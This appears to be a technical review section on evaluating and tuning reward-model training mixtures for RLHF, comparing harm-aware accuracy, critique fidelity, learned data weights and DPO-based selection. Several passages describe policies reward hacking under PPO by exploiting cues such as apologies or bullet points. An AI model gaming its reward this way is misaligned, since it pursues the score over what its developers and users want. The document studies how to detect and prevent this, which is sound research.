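Stronger optimization can expose differences between reward models that best-of-N does not. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several ways of training a reward model on the same 3B Llama base, with a 13B reward model as the true reward. Three of these reward models perform about equally well in best-of-N, but two of the three degrade quickly under PPO because of reward hacking.

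*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. If apologies determine the ranking in only one test pair in a hundred, this error lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. But unlike independent noise, the error depends on a feature the policy can add to any response, so once training reinforces apologies, they can appear in every response.

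One countermeasure is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrinks from one round to the next and that improvements level off after about three rounds.

Whether upweighting a source improves the policy depends on which kind of error the source reduces. If labelling mistakes are independent, adding more pairs tends to average them out, which should improve both ranking accuracy and the policy. But upweighting a source can also strengthen a cue that the policy then exploits. For example, refusals often begin with an apology, so extra safety data could raise the Safety score while increasing the reward for apologies on all kinds of prompts.

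## What a mixture can be tuned against instead

The alternatives to a category score differ in how directly they test the reward model's effect on the policy. Some change how a test counts errors, others replace the benchmark's items with pairs from the intended use, and the most direct involve training policies and measuring the results. The resources required increase in roughly that order.

### Excusing harmless errors

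Shang and colleagues turned their classification of reward errors into a measure called harm-aware accuracy, which takes account of what the policy already writes. Let V̄(x) be the average reward of responses sampled from the policy for prompt x. An item with a preferred response y⁺ and rejected responses y_1, …, y_K counts as correct if

max_k r(x, y_k) < max{ r(x, y⁺), V̄(x) }.

Ordinary accuracy has only r(x, y⁺) on the right-hand side. If a reward model scores the preferred response 0.1 and the rejected one 0.4, ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't count it if the policy's own responses average 0.9, because training would make both responses less likely. If they average 0.2, it does, because training would push the policy towards the worse response.

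The team tested the measure using its experiments with 13 reward models and four small policies, running each combination three times with ArmoRM as the true reward. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward across the reward models. It also shows the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy. All values are calculated from the published scores.

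| Policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, ordinary | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy improves the correlation for the two Llama policies but barely changes it for the others. On Qwen, the two measures are almost the same. Qwen is a base model without instruction tuning, so its responses probably score too low for the exception to apply. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 before chance is unlikely to explain it, and none does. Shang and colleagues say that the correlations can stay weak and that evaluating reward models robustly remains an open problem.

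A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy. InternLM2 1.8B, one of the 13 reward models, agrees with ArmoRM on 82.8% of the test pairs. It gave the OLMo policy the largest gain of any reward model, but it lowered the true reward of the 1B Llama policy by 1.9 and of the Qwen policy by 1.0, while the other 12 improved both. Its harm-aware accuracy is nearly the same for OLMo (85.4%) and the 1B Llama (85.0%), so the new measure doesn't detect the difference either.

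The choice of prompts mattered more than the formula. When the team measured ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 items relabelled by ArmoRM, the correlations were −0.24 for the 3B Llama policy, −0.40 for the 1B one and −0.89 for OLMo. The OLMo gains were all between 0.21 and 0.28, so a bad choice there would have made little absolute difference.

Harm-aware accuracy takes little compute to measure. The team sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts, and a developer can reuse them for every candidate mixture. As a tuning target, however, it can rise even if the reward model ranks responses no better. This happens when a mixture raises the scores of the policy's own responses relative to the test responses, which raises V̄. Data written by models related to the policy could have that effect, given the bias towards familiar models that Malik and colleagues measured.

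### Checking a reward model's reasons

A test of generative reward models can check their critiques as well as their verdicts. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 8B policy with each of two such models, Qwen3 14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on independent tests while the other kept improving.

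The two reward models differed much more in their critiques than in their verdicts. When RRM-32B judged a HelpSteer3 pair correctly, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3 14B. In the paper's example of such a mismatch, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the comforting reply, but only because that reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to use bullet points rather than to comfort the user.

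The team's fidelity score counts an item only if both the verdict and the reason are right:

fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with a mismatched reason).

For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, this is 74.7 × 0.41 = 30.6. The table shows how each measure correlates with the average score of the trained policies. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores and leave out RRM-32B.

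| Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| Fidelity | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Fidelity does better in every column, but much of its lead comes from one reward model. Without RRM-32B, the correlation for label accuracy on HelpSteer3 rises from 0.366 to 0.81. The other six models are all versions of Qwen3 8B and 14B, so the comparison also covers a narrow range of models.

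Lai and colleagues then trained reward models to give both correct verdicts and correct reasons. A policy trained with a 14B model of this kind averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 when the reward model was trained on the same preference data but rewarded only for correct verdicts. The reward model improved without any change in source weights. Most of the policy's gain was in open-ended conversation, though. All six policies in the published results scored below the starting policy on the AIME 2025 math competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

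Fidelity takes more work to measure than accuracy because a strong language model has to write the reference explanations and judge whether each critique matches them. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro for both jobs. It also had the fewest mismatched reasons of the models they tested, as one would expect if the references reflect its own way of reasoning. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't output reasons, so fidelity can't be used to tune most of the mixtures discussed so far.

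### More responses per prompt

RewardBench 2 already improves on pairwise comparison by having the reward model pick the best of four responses. If a reward model scored the correct response above each wrong one independently with probability p, it would get the item right with probability p³. Pairwise accuracies of 90% and 92% would become 73% and 78%, which makes two close candidates easier to tell apart.

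In practice the gain is smaller, because errors cluster on the same prompts. If errors were independent, the cleaned Skywork Llama model's 79.7% on pairs would imply 51% in the four-way format, but it scores 71.8%. Extra responses also can't correct for unsuitable prompts or authors. The PPO plateau appears with RewardBench 2 too. If the extra responses come from the policy itself, the test becomes best-of-N on recorded samples, which a developer can rerun for each new mixture with little compute.

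### Learning weights from a target set

A developer who tunes by hand changes a weight and sees whether the score rises. Driss and colleagues instead calculate which changes would help. They start with a target set, a fairly small collection of trusted preference pairs from the intended use. Let A(w) be the reward model that results from training with weight w_i on pair i, and let L′ be its loss on the target set. The objective is to find the weights that minimise

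L′( A(w) ), with every w_i ≥ 0.

All weights start at 1, and each update changes them to

w ← max( 0, w − η ∇_w L′( A(w) ) ).

The gradient with respect to a pair's weight measures how the target loss would change if that pair counted slightly more during training. For a single training step, it is proportional to −g_i · g_target, where g_i is the gradient of the loss on pair i and g_target is the gradient of the loss on the target set. The same dot product determines whether training on one source raises the loss on another. Pairs that lower the target loss gain weight, and pairs that raise it lose weight.

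A pair used early in training also affects what the model learns from later pairs, so Driss and colleagues differentiate through long stretches of training. To limit the computation, they divide a run into up to 20 segments and update the pair weights after each. A version that differentiates through only one step needs less computation but did significantly worse. The same method can weight whole sources, because the gradient for a source's weight is the sum of the gradients for its pairs.

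In the main comparison, the half-billion-parameter reward model again trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The target set contained 6,796 technical pairs, and the same number were held out for testing. The learned weights gave a held-out loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best method that only selects pairs, and about 0.68 for training without weights. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 56%, 54% and 51% for the preferred response. Weighting clearly helped, but the resulting model was still poor at judging technical answers.

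A much smaller target set can also work. The team tried several budgets of technical pairs with a base of 33,000 votes. At every budget, reserving 250 pairs as the target and training on the rest gave a lower held-out loss than using all the pairs as the target or all of them for training. To spread the computation further, they learned a formula that predicts a pair's weight from its text, and it worked on votes that weren't used to fit it. Pair weights learned with the small model, applied unchanged, also lowered the loss of reward models with up to 7 billion parameters.

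The target can also be a ranking of language models instead of a loss on pairs. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues chose weights so that ranking the models by the average reward of their responses would match the ranking from human votes. They still trained the reward model itself with the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Training loss | Target for the weights | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
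|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | None | 0.541 |
| Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry loss | 0.565 |
| Bradley–Terry | Model ranking | 0.625 |
| Model ranking | None | 0.325 |

Across nine more splits, each with different language models held out, the median correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights tuned for the loss and 0.95 with weights tuned for the ranking. So a developer can tune the weights for a goal that works badly as a training loss.

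However, a reward model could rank language models well by recognising the general style of strong ones, while training with PPO requires it to tell apart two responses by the same policy. None of the main experiments trains a policy, so it is unknown whether the lower loss or the better ranking would lead to a better one. There is also little evidence for purpose-built test sets in general. The personalized benchmark by Ma and colleagues matched PPO rankings better than two other test sets on all four measures of agreement, but the comparison included only six reward models.

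### Using trained policies as the target

A developer can also compare the policies that different mixtures produce, without using a proxy. The clearest examples use DPO, which trains the policy directly on the mixture.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes how its developers chose prompts for DPO. They began with 100,000 examples drawn almost evenly from their pool, with chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection capped at 35%. They then tested individual domains, partly by combining 50,000 examples of the base mixture with 50,000 from a single domain. Increasing a domain's share did not consistently improve scores on the matching evaluation.

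*Olmo 3* explains that a prompt's domain doesn't determine the contrast between the two responses. If the chosen and rejected answers to a math problem reach the same result but one is friendlier, the pair teaches friendliness. Counting it as math data would be misleading, whether the mixture is for DPO or a reward model.

*When Data is the Algorithm* describes a similar search that led to a mixture called UltraMix. The researchers filtered five public datasets by prompt quality and by agreement with a reward model, which left 170,000 pairs. After finding weak results in code and instruction following, they added 17,000 math and code pairs. Finally, they added 3,000 pairs for information seeking and reasoning. The table shows the results for a Llama 3.1 8B policy, with TuluDPO, the best single dataset, for comparison.

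| DPO data | Average of 14 benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, about 270,000 pairs | 54.0 | 79.5 | 22.7 | 67.2 | 80.4 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 | 54.2 | 80.0 | 21.2 | 65.6 | 79.4 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 | 55.4 | 80.9 | 22.0 | 68.1 | 80.2 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 | 56.0 | 82.5 | 23.6 | 69.1 | 81.1 |

The last step added no math pairs, yet both math scores rose. The average also rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points on all eight policies tested, so luck in a single run is unlikely to explain the gain. As in *Olmo 3*, a skill can improve without more data from its own domain.

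The published shares of each domain, such as 24.8%, 22.1% and 19.6% for math in the three versions, are less reliable. If they were correct, the number of math pairs would have fallen from about 42,000 to 41,000 at the second step, and the number of coding pairs would have fallen too, although the researchers had only added pairs of those two kinds. The benchmark results don't depend on these shares, but any conclusion about the best share of math would.

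Tuning a mixture against trained policies can also overfit through selection. The researchers revised UltraMix after seeing its benchmark scores, then reported the final version on the same 14 benchmarks. Tests on six more policies showed that the gains weren't specific to Llama or Qwen, but checking whether they extend beyond those 14 benchmarks would require new ones.

These results only partly apply to reward models. DPO and reward model training use the same Bradley–Terry loss, so wrong labels and misleading contrasts can harm both. Experiments by Ivison and colleagues also suggest some transfer, since UltraFeedback alone came out ahead in both their DPO and PPO comparisons.

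But a policy trained with DPO learns only from the responses in the mixture. A reward model also has to score new responses, and a policy trained with PPO can learn to produce the ones that the reward model overrates. A small source of adversarial pairs might therefore do little for a DPO policy but keep a reward model from rewarding an exploitable cue. In PPO, the training prompts also determine which skills the policy practises, whereas in DPO the mixture supplies both the prompts and the preferences. A developer can use DPO runs to find bad sources with little compute, but shouldn't copy the best DPO shares into a reward model's mixture without testing them.

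### From a leaderboard to a final choice

Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to "take the recipe" of a top reward model rather than its checkpoint. That means training a new reward model with the same data and settings, but starting from a model in the policy's own lineage, to avoid the losses that their Llama-based reward models caused.

The recipe may need changes too. For their Tulu policy, the Skywork mix matched the Tulu mix only once the two were pooled.

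The possible targets compare as follows:

| Target | Main cost per mixture | Evidence from trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-aware accuracy | Scoring test pairs and shared policy samples | Correlations from −0.18 to 0.40 across four policies |
| Fidelity | A strong language model to check each critique | Correlations above 0.9, largely because of one reward model |
| Loss on a target set | Little by hand; repeated training runs to learn the weights | None |
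| DPO results | One policy training and its evaluation | Direct for DPO, partial for reward models |
| Reinforcement learning results | A reward model, a policy training and its evaluation | Direct, for the prompts and run length tested |

No single target is both easy to measure and reliable, which suggests using several in stages. The following procedure is an inference from the evidence, and none of these studies tested it as a whole.

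1. Fix the policy and the reinforcement learning prompts first. Sample the policy's responses to a few hundred of those prompts, and have qualified people or an answer key label pairs of them. Set half aside for the final check.
2. Train every candidate reward model from the policy's own checkpoint or a close relative, and include ranked responses to the reinforcement learning prompts, or to similar ones, in every mixture.
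3. Use benchmark scores only to reject poor mixtures. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, a cut-off between 42 and 49 on RewardBench 2 would have removed the reversed-label controls and kept every matched model, but the right cut-off will differ elsewhere.
4. Compare the remaining candidates on the labelled pairs and by best-of-N on the intended tasks. Keep three or four, including the mixture currently in use.
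5. Run short policy trainings with each finalist, using the same settings and more than one random seed.

The fourth step would have caught the Skywork-only mixture in those experiments. It would not have caught the Llama-based reward models, which did well in best-of-N, but the second step covers that case.

Each finalist needs repeated runs because the differences between them will be small. The 0.8-point gap between the two identical Tulu runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points per run. On that rough estimate, a developer would need about three runs of each mixture to detect a true difference of one point.

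Short runs also favor reward models that improve the policy quickly, and they can end before the policy starts to exploit an error in the reward model. The developer therefore needs to do at least one run of the planned length with the winning mixture and evaluate several checkpoints on tests that weren't used to select it.
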